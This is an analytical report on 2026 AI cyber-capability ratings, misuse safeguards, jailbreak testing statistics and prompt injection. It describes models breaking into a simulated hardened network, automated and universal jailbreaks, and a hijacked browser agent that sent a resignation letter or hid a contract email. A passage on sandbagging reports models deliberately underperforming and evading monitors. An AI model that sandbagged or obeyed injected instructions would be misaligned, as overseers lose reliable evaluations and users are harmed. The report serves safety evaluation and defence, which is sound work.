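Experts also tried Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Against the browser, it built a complete attack that could run commands on a computer when someone opened a file. Against the operating system, it combined several flaws to get from an ordinary user's account to full control of the machine.

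Outside testers judged Astra slightly less capable. In tests by Irregular, a security company, Astra succeeded in 100% of simulated network attacks and 100% of exercises in finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 94% and 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concludes that attackers using the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but reports that Astra did not successfully attack any "fully hardened" target.

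A threshold that depends on the word "hardened" is hard to apply to this result. OpenAI's testers called their browser hardened, but Irregular had harder targets, and the definition does not specify how hard a target must be to qualify. It is also unclear whether one browser and one operating system amount to "many" critical systems. OpenAI chose the stricter label despite these doubts, which seems right because a mistaken Critical rating would only lead to some unnecessary precautions.

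Two days later, OpenAI released the model, at first limiting advanced security work to a small group of testers. It warned that the safeguards for everyone else would sometimes stop legitimate work. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), this could include long tasks unrelated to security. ChatGPT users might have to review the flagged action, while for programmers who connect their own software to the model, the task would stop.

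OpenAI's highest rating for hacking ability led to a delay of a few weeks and a restricted release. As the company applies its rules, no amount of hacking ability is enough by itself to prevent a release. Once a model reaches the threshold, the decision depends on how good its safeguards are.

The decision rule allows this, but it also requires the safeguards to improve as the model does. If a stronger model doubled the damage from each successful attacker in the invented example, the break-even failure rate would fall from 0.8% to 0.4%. OpenAI required Astra's safeguards to "robustly prevent" attackers from using its Critical abilities, but an outsider cannot tell from those words what failure rate would have stopped the launch. A threshold that triggers restrictions is only as strict as the test those restrictions must pass, so it should specify a maximum failure rate.

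### When every new model is Critical

OpenAI gave three more models the Critical rating in November. It released GPT-6 Cyber only to vetted customers, as NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* reports, but released GPT-6.2 Astra and the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol to ordinary subscribers.

In an OpenAI test based on recently disclosed browser flaws, GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts, up from 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). GPT-6.2 Sol reached 50.5% and costs programmers a quarter as much to use as GPT-6.2 Astra. An attacker who got past Sol's safeguards could therefore make about four times as many attempts for the same money, if the two models use similar amounts of text.

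All of these models have the same label because OpenAI has no level above Critical. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, raises the possibility of adding one. Without a higher level, the rating cannot distinguish a model that has just reached Critical from one that far exceeds it, and no further improvement in hacking triggers new precautions.

OpenAI tightened the restrictions anyway, and acknowledged that this would hinder some legitimate research. Infobae reports that the new models are therefore less useful than GPT-6 Astra for security work that OpenAI permits. OpenAI planned to offer a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that refuses fewer requests, but only to a smaller group that it approves separately. These choices were reasonable, but OpenAI made them at its own discretion, not because a higher rating required them. If OpenAI added a further level at which it committed to limiting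 access or not releasing a model at all, "too much" would at least have a definite meaning.

### How close the tests come to a real attack

The hardest public test of these models so far came after their release. On 1 December 2026, AISI reported that both versions of Astra had broken into Zero Energy, a simulated company network designed to be much better protected than the one Mythos Preview faced. AISI built it with SpecterOps, a security company, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections, and no planted way in.

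AISI told the models to gain administrative control of the research section and gave them no other guidance. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) and Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, give the results:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
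| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI left out one GPT-6 Astra run because an unrelated technical fault had cut it short. Twelve successes in twelve runs are much less likely to be luck than three in ten runs. A model with a true success rate below about 78% would succeed in all twelve less than 5% of the time.

AISI also observed the models working in a new way, forming hypotheses about the protected services, designing experiments to test them, and building or repairing their own tools. This behavior is close to the part of the Critical definition about attacking hardened targets with new strategies when given only a broad goal, and it is outside evidence for OpenAI's September rating.

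The test was easier than a real attack in several ways, many of which Help Net Security lists. The models ran without their safeguards, which is the right way to test ability but doesn't show what an ordinary customer could do. One standard Windows protection was off because it worked badly in the simulation. A configuration error also let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant them to break into first, though they still had no passwords. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users.

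The lack of defenders is probably the most important difference. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines, but no person or AI system was watching for intruders and responding to them. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run lasted 15 hours, which would give an alert security team a fair chance to catch it. Irregular's figures also suggest that these models are relatively weak at hiding. GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on evasion, compared with its predecessor's 51%, though it improved in the other two categories.

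Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against treating the Zero Energy result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization today. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he also said the result gives no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

But Haigh also thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British corporate networks on their own. Both statements can be true because many real companies have weaker protection than Zero Energy did. The test may also understate what attackers could achieve. AISI expects that better supporting software, a larger budget or human guidance could improve the results, and it did not measure how much the models would help a human hacker.

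OpenAI may have put its line in the wrong place. Its Critical definition is about hardened targets, but a criminal looking for money can avoid them. A model that could break into ordinary firms for a few hundred dollars each might do more total damage than one that occasionally breaks into a bank, yet the first might only count as High. A better threshold would include the cost of a successful attack on ordinary networks as well as the difficulty of the hardest target the model can beat.

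### From a flaw to damage

A high score for writing exploits can also exaggerate the harm a model would do. Most of the browser flaws in OpenAI's tests had already been disclosed. A patch protects the people who install it, so the model's score of 53.5% measures the danger to those who haven't. The NCSC now advises organizations to deal with flaws within hours instead of days, and the skill becomes less useful to attackers as more organizations do so.

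An attacker also has to do more than break in. Zero Energy ended when the model obtained the key to an administrator's account. A criminal would still have to find something valuable, steal or lock it, and get paid without being caught. AISI pointed out that real attackers would need to get into the network first, deal with the model's safeguards and monitoring, and avoid or outpace the defenders.

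Some of these obstacles are smaller for a state agency than for an amateur. Others depend on the victim, and a developer cannot test them in a laboratory. A capability test therefore gives roughly an upper estimate of the damage from a typical attack by the model alone, and a developer that treated every successful test run as a successful crime would withhold too much.

### Tests that stop being informative

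Developers and governments are also running out of hard tests. Human experts spent five months building Zero Energy, and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on its first attempt, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*. "We expected this range to remain a challenge for much longer", said Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive. GPT-6 Astra had already scored 100% on ExploitBench and on two of Irregular's three categories.

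Once a model gets full marks on a test, the test cannot show whether the next model is better. Thezvi reports that Irregular's results showed no improvement from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, while in AISI's test the median cost of a successful attack fell by 61%. A developer who looked only at success rates would have missed that change. Scores on Irregular's challenges could still rise, since the 15 hardest remain unsolved.

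Low scores may also become less trustworthy, because a model can recognize that it is being tested and deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform on purpose without detection. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognizing tests, and thezvi suspects that it held back in some of them, mainly those on biology. It can hardly have held back on Zero Energy, which it solved in all twelve attempts. High scores are therefore enough to justify restricting a model, but low scores are a poor reason to lift restrictions if the model may have known it was being tested.

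AISI plans to better isolate its network and to test models from starting points both outside and inside it. This will help to distinguish how well a model breaks in from how well it moves around afterwards. Adding a live security team would be even more useful, because there is so little evidence on whether these models can avoid being caught.

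## Safeguards against misuse and how far a release can rest on them

The Astra models that broke into Zero Energy ran without the safeguards customers get, as Help Net Security points out. If GPT-6.2 Astra can break into a well-protected network for $168, the case for selling it to the public depends almost entirely on how often those safeguards fail.

### What each layer does

Refusal training changes the model itself. The developer shows the model many dangerous requests and rewards it for declining them. But the developer also trains the model to be useful, and a believable story can lead it to help instead of refuse, as it did for the hackers who attacked the Mexican government. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, considers it an open question whether such training can reliably solve robustness problems.

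Classifiers are separate models that monitor the main model's conversations. They are smaller than the main model and perform only one task, so a story that works on the main model may not work on them. A developer can also retrain a classifier within weeks without changing the main model.

Identity checks screen the user rather than what the user writes. They make it harder to open a new account after a ban, and they let the developer give known defenders more freedom. Monitoring covers many conversations at once, so it can catch an attacker who splits an attack into harmless-looking pieces, though often too late to prevent the first harm. It also requires records. Anthropic keeps Claude Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, and admits in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that this policy has real drawbacks with customers.

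Developers combine these layers because each one has gaps, an approach they call defense in depth. If three layers each miss one dangerous request in ten, and their misses are unrelated, only one in 1,000 gets past all three. But if one dangerous request in 20 uses a disguise that fools every layer, at least 50 in 1,000 get through, even though each layer still misses only one in ten.

Shared failures like this are likely. The main model and the classifiers may have learned from similar examples, so a trick missing from those examples can fool them all. A criminal using an account stolen from a security firm will pass the identity check, and the people monitoring the account expect a security firm to make odd requests. Attackers also search for these shared failures, since an input that beats only one layer gets them nothing. *GPT-5.6 The System Card*, a commentary on OpenAI's safety documentation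 for an earlier model, includes the warning that "no single safeguard is sufficient against determined or adaptive misuse", and this also applies to several safeguards with the same weakness.

### Why a stricter classifier blocks more honest work

A programmer who wants to repair some code and a criminal who wants to attack it can send a model the same request to find the security flaws in that code. Security people call an ability that serves both purposes dual-use. No classifier can tell identical requests apart by reading them, so the model's developer has to block both or allow both unless it knows something about who is asking.

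Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the model's classifiers, which block clearly harmful requests, such as one for a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as a request to find flaws. They also block a "safety margin" of requests that are probably innocent but have a small chance of being harmful. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing that users would find it frustrating.

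A safeguard can block many honest users for each criminal it stops, because honest users greatly outnumber criminals. Suppose a million people ask a model to look for software flaws, and 100 of them are criminals. A classifier that stops 99 of the criminals and 5% of everyone else would block about 50,000 honest users, or roughly 500 for each criminal. A looser setting might block only 1% of honest users, about 40,000 fewer people, but let through ten criminals instead of one.

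Whether that is a good trade depends on how much damage each attacker would do. In the invented example above, each attacker who gets past the safeguards adds $25 million of damage, so nine add $225 million. The strict setting is worth keeping unless the average blocked request was worth more than about $5,600 to an honest user. If each attacker added only $25,000, that threshold would be $5.60, and the looser setting would probably be better. A classifier that is strict enough for a model like Fable 5 would be far too strict for an ordinary chatbot.

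Developers publish more about the attacks their safeguards block than about the legitimate work they block. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that a new classifier blocked one particular jailbreak in over 99% of cases. It also acknowledged that the classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but didn't say how much more often. Ruby on Rails (2026), a project that makes a popular tool for building websites, provides one of the few outside indications of this effect. It compared 17 models on programming tasks and remarked that Fable 5.1 "does security work now", which implies that Fable 5 had been reluctant to do it. The older model still succeeded in 57 of 63 runs, against 58 for the newer one, so its reluctance did little harm to ordinary programming in this test.

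A developer can make false alarms less disruptive by passing a blocked request to a weaker model, as Anthropic does, so that the user gets a worse answer instead of none. It can also verify professional defenders and loosen the classifier for them. Neither method helps an unverified volunteer who maintains free software and needs the strongest model to find a difficult flaw.

### Why a perfect test record proves so little

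If each attempt to get past the safeguards succeeds with probability q, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)^n

This chance grows quickly with the number of attempts:

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
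| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

A safeguard can withstand thousands of test attempts and still probably fail against a persistent attacker. If testers make 3,000 independent attempts to get past it and all of them fail, the developer can be 95% confident that the true success rate is no higher than about 0.1%, because at that rate 3,000 straight failures would happen only about 5% of the time. But the rate could still be 0.1%, in which case an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once.

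A computer can easily make a thousand attempts to get past an AI system's refusal. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how, after an AI system refused to answer a dangerous chemistry question, AISI's testers sent it thousands of automated prompts until it answered.

The developer needs more testing to show a low failure rate per attacker, because each attacker can try many times. In the earlier example the break-even rate was 0.8%. If each attacker makes 1,000 attempts, the success rate per attempt has to be below about one in 125,000. To show this with 95% confidence, the developer would need some 373,000 failed attempts in a row. Automated testing can produce that many attempts, but they would have to be as varied and clever as those of real attackers.

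Real attackers also adapt, so a calculation that assumes independent attempts overstates how strong the defense is. An attacker can learn from each refusal and adjust the next request, which raises the chance of success as the attack goes on. After one success, the attacker can often reuse the same trick or sell it. Testers can only try the tricks they know or can invent, and somebody may discover a better one soon after launch. In February 2026 AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an attack that automates at least part of the work that had needed an expert. It generates universal jailbreaks, which work for a wide range of harmful requests, against the best-defended systems.

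Bans help the defense by limiting how many times an attacker can try. Suppose each attempt at misuse has a 0.1% chance of success, and each failed attempt has a 1% chance of getting the account closed. An attacker with one account succeeds before being banned only about 9% of the time, no matter how many attempts they are willing to make. With ten accounts, the chance of success rises to about 61%, nearly the same as with 1,000 attempts and no bans. Monitoring therefore depends heavily on identity checks, because closing accounts achieves little if criminals can buy new ones for a few dollars.

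### What testers have found

Public results suggest that the best safeguards have become much harder to beat, but safeguards differ greatly between developers. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, records universal jailbreaks in every system that AISI had tested. It also reports that experts needed 40 times as long to find jailbreaks for biological misuse in one model as in another released six months earlier. Xander Davies, who leads AISI's testing of safeguards, gave the times as about 10 minutes for the earlier model and 7 hours for the later one, which is still less than one working day.

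Progress was uneven. In the summary of his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) reports that it took 5 hours to bypass safeguards against biological misuse, but 10 minutes to bypass those against other harmful content. Developers had evidently put their effort into the danger that worried them most, so strong protection against biological misuse was no evidence of strong protection against hacking. Davies also found that open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. More capable models were not reliably harder to break, since differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. Developers therefore have to build safeguards for the next model and cannot expect it to be safer merely because it is more capable.

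In May 2026, The Star reported that Davies's team had broken the protections on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours and obtained hacking advice. This is close to the seven hours for biology, but the two figures measure different things and do not show a trend.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), published in July by the safety research organization FAR.AI, offers a more useful comparison because it reports attacks on four leading models under identical conditions and estimates their cost. The tests covered chemical, biological and cyber misuse. The safeguards on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for under $300, and Grok's weakest area cost only $24. Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000. That figure is a lower limit because the testers stopped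 without finding one, so the true price could be slightly or much higher.

OpenAI had prepared for this kind of attack. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that the company spent several weeks looking for weaknesses in the model's safeguards and then began with a limited preview. Such preparation, more than any general property of language models, probably explains why two of the four models resisted the attack and two did not.

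Fable 5 had the longest record of testing. Anthropic says that it, the US government, AISI and several private organizations attacked the model's safeguards for thousands of hours in total before launch without finding a universal jailbreak. That is impressive next to six or seven hours, but it does not rule out a large risk. If the total was 3,000 hours and each hour counts as one independent attempt, the testers could be 95% confident only that the chance of success was below about 0.1% an hour. Twenty-five people working full time put in 1,000 hours in a week, so a state agency with a team of that size could have had up to a 63% chance of finding a universal jailbreak in its first week. The real chance may be far lower, but 3,000 hours of testing would not be enough to show that.

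### The Claude Fable 5 episode

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, two months after withholding Mythos Preview. On the same day it gave Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing. Anthropic considered the model too dangerous for the public without the additional safeguards in Fable 5. To prepare for the public release, the company had moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of people working on safeguards.

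On 12 June, Anthropic received an order from the US government under its export control powers. The order barred all foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, including people living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* calls this the administration's first order to an AI company to restrict access to a model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised other AI companies to consider whether they also needed a way to check nationality.

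#### What the government alleged

The letter did not explain the government's concern in detail. Anthropic wrote that evening that it understood the government to believe someone had found a way to jailbreak Fable 5. Officials had given the company only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws.

Accounts differ on where the technique came from. The Next Web's *Anthropic spent six months warning the world about AI*, written a few days into the shutdown, traces the order to a jailbreak posted on X on 10 June. Anthropic's fuller account of 30 June traces it to a report by researchers at Amazon, and the Center for AI Safety also points to Amazon. The later account is probably better, since Anthropic had by then spent two weeks going through the evidence with the government and Amazon.

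According to that account, the Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws. In one case, it also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic's first statement was somewhat more favorable to the company, mentioning only the identification of "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities".

#### What Anthropic replied

Anthropic warned at launch that probably nobody could make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and it repeated on 12 June that someone would likely find a universal jailbreak eventually. It aimed to keep most jailbreaks narrow, to make universal ones very hard to develop, and to use monitoring to catch those who succeeded. The company argued that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product with hundreds of millions of users, and that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model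 deployments".

It also argued that the jailbreak had given attackers nothing new. Anthropic tested other models and found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested could write the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much older model. In the decision rule, r was close to zero for this jailbreak because attackers could have done the same damage without Fable 5.

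This is a strong reply to the evidence in the Amazon report, provided that Anthropic's tests were fair. But the comparison covers only the flaws that the Amazon researchers happened to find, and Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview partly for its ability to find flaws. The more important test would be to apply the same technique to harder code and see whether Fable 5 found flaws that the weaker models missed. Anthropic maintained that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos-class models, but an outsider would need the results of that test to be sure. Anthropic also classed every jailbreak reported so far as minor, meaning that it reached into the safety margin or slightly beyond but not to the harmful core.

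The Center for AI Safety made a more general argument for the government's side. Anthropic itself had decided that the version without safeguards was too risky for the public. If users could easily break the safeguards on Fable 5, the center argued, it could pose a similar danger, large enough that governments might step in if another technology posed it. This argument depends on the safeguards being easy to break. Thousands of hours of testing suggest that the dangerous abilities were not easy to reach, even if routine work on flaws was.

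#### What changed

On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for selected US organizations. *Fable's Return and Fallout* quotes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote of "significant progress" in the negotiations. The government lifted its controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned to users the next day. Mythos 5 therefore came back first, although it had fewer safeguards. Its protection came from knowing who the users were, since the government had approved them.

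Anthropic had meanwhile trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It said that in the remaining cases, the model might give information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reviewed the safeguards before the government lifted its export controls, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*. Anthropic reported that CAISI had tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong".

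The new classifier probably did little to reduce the danger. It stopped one known technique, but somebody was about as likely as before to find another. Fable 5 also passed the blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic's tests showed could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration. An attacker could therefore still get the same result unless the safeguards on Opus 4.8 stopped the request. Honest programmers also faced more false alarms. If CAISI judged even the old safeguards to be extraordinarily strong, the technical case for an 18-day shutdown was weak.

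The episode did show the value of a reversible release. Anthropic disabled both models on the day it received the order. If the jailbreak had been as serious as the government feared, the shutdown would have stopped its use within hours.

#### A scale for jailbreaks

Part of the dispute arose because there was no agreed way to tell a serious jailbreak from a trivial one. Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Each jailbreak would get four scores, for how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily others can obtain it. The company also opened a program for outside researchers to report jailbreaks of Fable 5, and planned a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

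Unlike Microsoft's DREAD, the scale takes into account what attackers could do without the jailbreak, so the Amazon jailbreak would get a low first score if Anthropic's tests were right. But the scale keeps DREAD's discoverability score, which rises sharply as soon as someone posts a technique online, so a developer should decide how to respond before that happens.

### The release hold of November 2026

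In June, Anthropic objected when the government stopped a release because of imperfect safeguards. By the end of November, it had paused releases of its own because its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that Dario Amodei thought stronger models needed, as Johnson quotes him. The pause was to last until the classifiers were good enough. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* shows that it was separate from the six-week postponement of training.

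Anthropic's two positions are compatible. In June it rejected the idea that any jailbreak at all should stop a release, but it did not claim that classifiers good enough for Fable 5 would be good enough for every later model. Because more dangerous models need better safeguards, a developer that keeps the same classifier while its models improve takes more risk with each release, even if the classifier's test results stay the same. Anthropic kept its existing models on sale, and Scripps News notes that the company had continued to update Mythos and Fable in the preceding months.

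The hold is the clearest case so far of a developer withholding models because of the quality of a safeguard. The government did not order it and, as far as is publicly known, no serious jailbreak prompted it. Anthropic made the decision 11 days after its stock market debut, when a delay was likely to be expensive. But Amodei did not specify in his sentence what the standard measures. It could be the share of attacks blocked, the hours an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak, or the rate of false alarms that customers will tolerate. A classifier could meet one of these standards and fail another. Until Anthropic publishes the measure, outsiders will not be able to tell whether the classifiers improved enough or the company lowered its standard.

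### Whether a breakable safeguard is good enough

Every safeguard may be breakable, but people disagree about what follows. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that "we can never reduce risks to precisely zero", but that the right choices can make them very small. On this view, a safeguard works if it makes attacks so expensive that few people attempt them. Others hold that where the damage could be extreme, a developer should treat a breakable safeguard as if it did not exist.

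Safeguards that are expensive to break should deter most criminals. An opportunist who could break one model's safeguards for $24 is unlikely to spend $14,000 and risk a ban to break another's. Banks and shops buy locks for the same reason, even though a skilled burglar could open them.

An attacker pays for a universal jailbreak once and can use it many times. Suppose the jailbreak costs $14,000 and each break-in then costs $168, the median price of a GPT-6.2 Astra success on Zero Energy. An attacker who breaks into 100 networks pays about $308 for each. If the developer notices and blocks the jailbreak after five break-ins, the price rises to nearly $3,000 each. The speed of detection therefore matters as much as the price of the jailbreak, and a developer that tests only how long its safeguards hold does not measure how quickly it would detect a break-in.

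There is some evidence that determined attackers get past safeguards. In September 2026 Anthropic described misuse of Claude that it had found and disrupted in the preceding months. The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic CEO wants AI companies to slow model development* (2026) reports that one operation linked to China hit about 50 organizations, and that attackers breached 14 of 42 European targets they had been tracking. These cases show that monitoring can catch serious attackers but too late to protect their first victims. They can't be used to estimate how often safeguards fail, because Anthropic chose its most notable cases.

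The stricter position is most convincing when a single failure could be a disaster. If the attacker in the earlier $45 billion example had no other way to carry out the attack, and withholding the model cost the public $200 million a year, a release would be worthwhile only if the yearly chance of that attack were below about 0.44%. To show this with 95% confidence, a developer would need about 670 year-long test campaigns by teams as capable as a state agency's, and all of them would have to fail. Nobody can run a test that large, so the developer can't prove that the safeguard is strong enough, even if it greatly reduces the risk.

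Taken literally, however, the stricter position goes too far. A model that withstands thousands of hours of attacks would count the same as one that can be broken for $24, and developers would have no reason to improve their safeguards. In this example, a safeguard that cut the yearly chance of a disaster from 50% to 1% would be worth billions of dollars, even if 1% were still too high for a release.

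How far a developer should rely on safeguards depends on the attacker. For opportunists, it can use independent testers' measurements of how often the safeguards fail and how much effort it takes to break them. For a state agency or a rich criminal group, it should assume that the safeguards will fail. The release may still be acceptable if such attackers already have an equally good model, or if monitoring would stop them before they did much damage. If neither is true, the developer should not offer the hacking ability to the public, however well its classifiers do in tests.

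A developer that is unsure of its safeguards can admit users gradually and watch for jailbreaks that its testers missed. *Staged release*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that this matters most when a developer is bad at preventing misuse, and adds little when everything else works well. Admitting users gradually will not reveal an attacker who waits for the full release before using a jailbreak, so it is better at finding common failures than rare and deliberate ones.

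Anthropic's decision to sell Fable to the public and keep Mythos for vetted organizations fits this approach, as long as users can't access the dangerous abilities in Fable. If a well-funded attacker can unlock them with a universal jailbreak, Fable needs the same restrictions as Mythos.

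## AI systems that attackers can take over

Checking who may use a model does little to protect its users. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a test on Atlas, a web browser with a built-in AI agent. OpenAI built a program that attacked the agent by putting a malicious email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email, followed its instructions and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter.

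As in other cases of prompt injection, the danger came from what the agent had access to. This one had access to an inbox and permission to send mail. A developer deciding whether to release such a product has to consider what it can access as well as how capable the model is.

### Why prompt injection has no complete fix

David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the NCSC published on its blog in December 2025, compares prompt injection with an older attack called SQL injection. Websites send commands to their databases in a language called SQL. A carelessly written site builds each command by joining its own text to whatever a visitor typed into a form, so a visitor can type something that the database runs as a command. The attack can expose or change an entire database.

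Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by design. The programmer fixes the command in advance and passes the visitor's text separately, as a value. The database never runs that text as a command, whatever it contains, so the protection also works against attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

A language model has no built-in separation between instructions and data. It receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and a stranger's email as one stream of text, and predicts what comes next. Developers can label the email as data and train the model to ignore commands in it. This makes an attack less likely to work, but nothing forces the model to behave as it was trained to.

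Even an enforced boundary would not settle every case, because people often want an agent to follow instructions it reads, such as the installation steps on a web page or the requests in a client's email. An instruction that is legitimate in one task can be an attack in another.

David C calls large language models (LLMs) "inherently confusable" and advises organizations to manage the risk of prompt injection, since they cannot remove it. They should use ordinary code, which works the same way whatever the model writes, to limit what the system can do, and watch for failed actions that could be an attacker practicing. They should also distrust any product that claims to stop prompt injection. Filters for known phrases are weak because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. If the remaining risk is unacceptable for a system's security, David C writes, "it may not be a good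 use case for LLMs."

This is in effect advice to withhold AI from certain uses, though the post does not list them. An obvious candidate is an agent that reads messages from outsiders and can also make large payments or control industrial machinery. The advice is mainly for the organizations that build such systems, which is sensible because a model's developer cannot know everything its customers will connect the model to. But it also applies directly to a developer that sells a finished browser or email assistant, because that developer has made the connections itself.

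### How often attackers succeed

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a public hijacking competition that Gray Swan, a security company, ran with AISI, CAISI and several AI developers. In the competition, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. They succeeded against every model, with success rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts (Claude Opus 4.5) to 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro). Successes kept rising in proportion to attempts, so the attackers were not running out of ways to hijack the models.

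In most of the tasks, an attack counted as successful only if the agent's final answer also gave the user no sign of it. In one task, the agent marked an email about an important contract deadline as read, left it out of its summary and gave the user an ordinary-looking report. Users can't report an attack they don't notice, so customer reports probably understate how often hijacking happens.

An attack success rate means little without the details of the test. In the competition, 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in another Gray Swan test, which used very strong attacks, attackers succeeded against the same model 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within a hundred. Anthropic measured a 1.4% success rate for attacks on the model in a browser extension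 with improved safeguards.

Gray Swan has since made standard tests from attacks that people devised in its competitions. Anthropic and OpenAI published these results in July and September 2026:

| Set of attacks | Model | One attempt | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,130 attacks | Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| 1,130 attacks | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| 1,130 attacks | Muse Spark (Meta) | – | 16.5% |
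| 1,130 attacks | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |
| 1,810 attacks | GPT-6 Astra | – | 8.5% |
| 1,810 attacks | GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 27.0% |

Both companies' newer models did much better than their predecessors, but the table does not show how Opus 5 compares with Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol did worse on the larger set of attacks, which suggests that set is harder, and Astra had safeguards switched on that the Claude models lacked.

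The success rates for 15 attempts are lower than they would be if the attempts were independent. If each attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol had an independent 3.1% chance of success, at least one of 15 would succeed about 38% of the time, not 20%. This is probably because attacks fail nearly every time on some tasks and succeed easily on others.

Anthropic's more demanding tests of Opus 5 show this unevenness. The attacks came from software that learns from its failures in the coding and screen-control tests, and from professional testers in the browser test. The figures are for the model with extended reasoning switched on:

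| Setting | Attempts per task | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Tasks broken, no safeguards | Tasks broken, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Browsing the web | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

In the screen-control test, about 15 of 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded, all in one of the 14 tasks. Attacks on that task worked about 7.5% of the time, so a customer whose work resembles it gets much less protection than the average suggests.

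Only months earlier, AI models were much easier to hijack when they controlled a screen. VentureBeat reports that in February 2026, attackers hijacked Claude Opus 4.6 on 17.8% of first attempts. By the 200th attempt, they had succeeded in 78.6% of cases, or 57.1% with safeguards. Those last two figures match 11 and 8 tasks out of 14, so this was probably much the same test as the one in which Opus 5 failed one task.

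More capable models are not reliably harder to hijack. When safeguards were off, attackers hijacked Claude Mythos 5 in 29.7% of browsing attempts, eight times the rate for Opus 5. With safeguards on, no attack worked. The vetted organizations that use Mythos 5 therefore depend heavily on those safeguards.

#### What the tests leave out

The Decoder based its headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* on the browsing test, in which the agent had no failures in 129 tasks. That result holds only with Anthropic's strongest safeguards switched on, which are a filter that inspects what the agent reads and a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. Even with these safeguards, the result is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 2.3% across similar tasks.

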